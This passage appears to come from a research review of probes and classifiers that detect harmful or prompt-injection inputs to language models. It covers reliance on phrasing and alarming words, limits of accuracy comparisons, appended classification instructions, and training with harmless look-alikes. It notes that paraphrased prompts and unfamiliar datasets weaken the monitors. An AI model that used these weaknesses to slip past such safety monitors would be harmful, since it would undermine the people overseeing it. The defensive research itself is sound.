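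The recovery after paraphrasing is consistent with the probes relying on phrasing, but they may label almost any unfamiliar text benign, as they did with most of HarmBench and AdvBench when those datasets were unseen. The missing control is a paraphrase of the original harmful prompts. If the probes still labeled those malicious, they would be using something other than phrasing, while benign labels would make the case for phrasing much stronger.

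The researchers also tested the probes on XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of these questions, so their output seems to depend on individual words as well as phrasing.

### Why similar accuracy is weak evidence

Wang and colleagues also trained a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model, on counts of words and short phrases. Its accuracy on new items from its training datasets ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. The researchers suggest that the probes may therefore rely on similar surface patterns.

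As with any shortcut predictor, a high score for the word-count model doesn't show that the probes use the same cues. When both classifiers are nearly perfect, even comparing their answers item by item reveals little. Suppose a probe is right on 99% of 200 test prompts and a word-count model on 97%, so the probe makes two errors and the word-count model six. They agree on 96% of the prompts if they share no errors and on 98% if the word-count model makes both of the probe's errors, so the comparison depends on only two prompts.

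Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about comparing people with image classifiers. When both are usually right, the few items they get wrong are the most informative. Computing kappa on correctness does not solve the shortage of errors. Klein and colleagues prove that a difference in accuracy limits how high kappa can go. In this example it could not exceed 0.49, even if the word-count model also made both of the probe's errors.

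An item-by-item comparison would be much more informative on the harmless rewrites and the unseen datasets, where the probes make many errors. If the word-count model classified most of the rewrites correctly, word counts could not explain the probes' errors on them.

### Can an added instruction make probes generalise?

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets. The models could evidently recognise harmful requests, even though the probes had not learned a signal that worked on new datasets.

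David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried to make that signal easier to read. They added a short text after the user's prompt and trained the probe on the activations at the end of that text. One version was an instruction to start the response by classifying the input as "malicious" or "benign". Another used the meaningless labels "A" and "B", and two controls contained no request for a classification.

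They used leave-one-dataset-out evaluation on 13 datasets, nine of which contained malicious prompts. For each of these nine, they ranked the malicious prompts against the same pool of benign ones, so they could compute an AUC even for datasets with only one class. The table gives the average change in AUC, in points, compared with no added text.

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
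|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| A request to read carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

Asking Llama and Gemma to classify the prompt improved the ranking, and the class names made little difference. In the earlier experiments with competing text features, an instruction barely affected the probes, but there it came before the passage. Here the probe reads the activations after the model has seen both the prompt and the instruction.

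Naming the real classes did help when the cut-off was set to flag at most 1% of benign prompts. For Llama, it raised the share of malicious prompts caught by 19.6 percentage points, whereas the A/B version lowered it by 8.4. For Gemma, both versions raised the share, by 24.2 points with the real class names and 17.6 with A/B.

The gains were largest on datasets where the probe had done badly. On HarmBench, the AUC for Llama rose from 80.9 to 91.1. Qwen's probe was already good without the added text and improved little. The classification request mattered less with probes that combine activations from the whole input. For one such probe on Gemma, adding an unrelated fact raised the AUC from 90.8 to 95.3, and adding the request to classify the prompt as malicious or benign raised it to 95.4.

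David and Fomin argue that the A/B result answers the earlier criticism about trigger words, because the improvement does not depend on attack vocabulary. That is true of the added instruction, but Wang and colleagues were concerned about alarming words in the prompts themselves, which the new probes can still respond to. David and Fomin do not claim to have answered the criticism about phrasing, shown that the probe detects harmfulness, or closed the gap that Fomin measured. Their results are good evidence that the probes transfer better between chat datasets. Testing the probes on XSTest and the harmless rewrites would show whether they also rely less on the two suspected cues.

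Kale and Vishwanath changed the training data instead, adding clean twins and harmless look-alikes labelled as benign. In familiar applications, this cut the median share of clean twins flagged from 80% to 17%, and of look-alikes from 98% to 11%. In new applications, the false alarm rates were also low, at 6% and 10%. But at the default cut-off, the new probes caught only 58% of attacks without special formatting, while the standard probes caught 95%, so part of the improvement came from flagging fewer prompts overall.

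Training a detector on harmless prompts from one source may not prevent false alarms on harmless prompts from another. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained detectors on harmless prompts written to look like attacks. This nearly eliminated false alarms on similar test prompts, but the detectors still flagged many harmless security-related prompts from public datasets. Adding more training examples of the same kind did not help. One detector had an F1 above 0.98 on its own test split but still flagged about a third of those public prompts.
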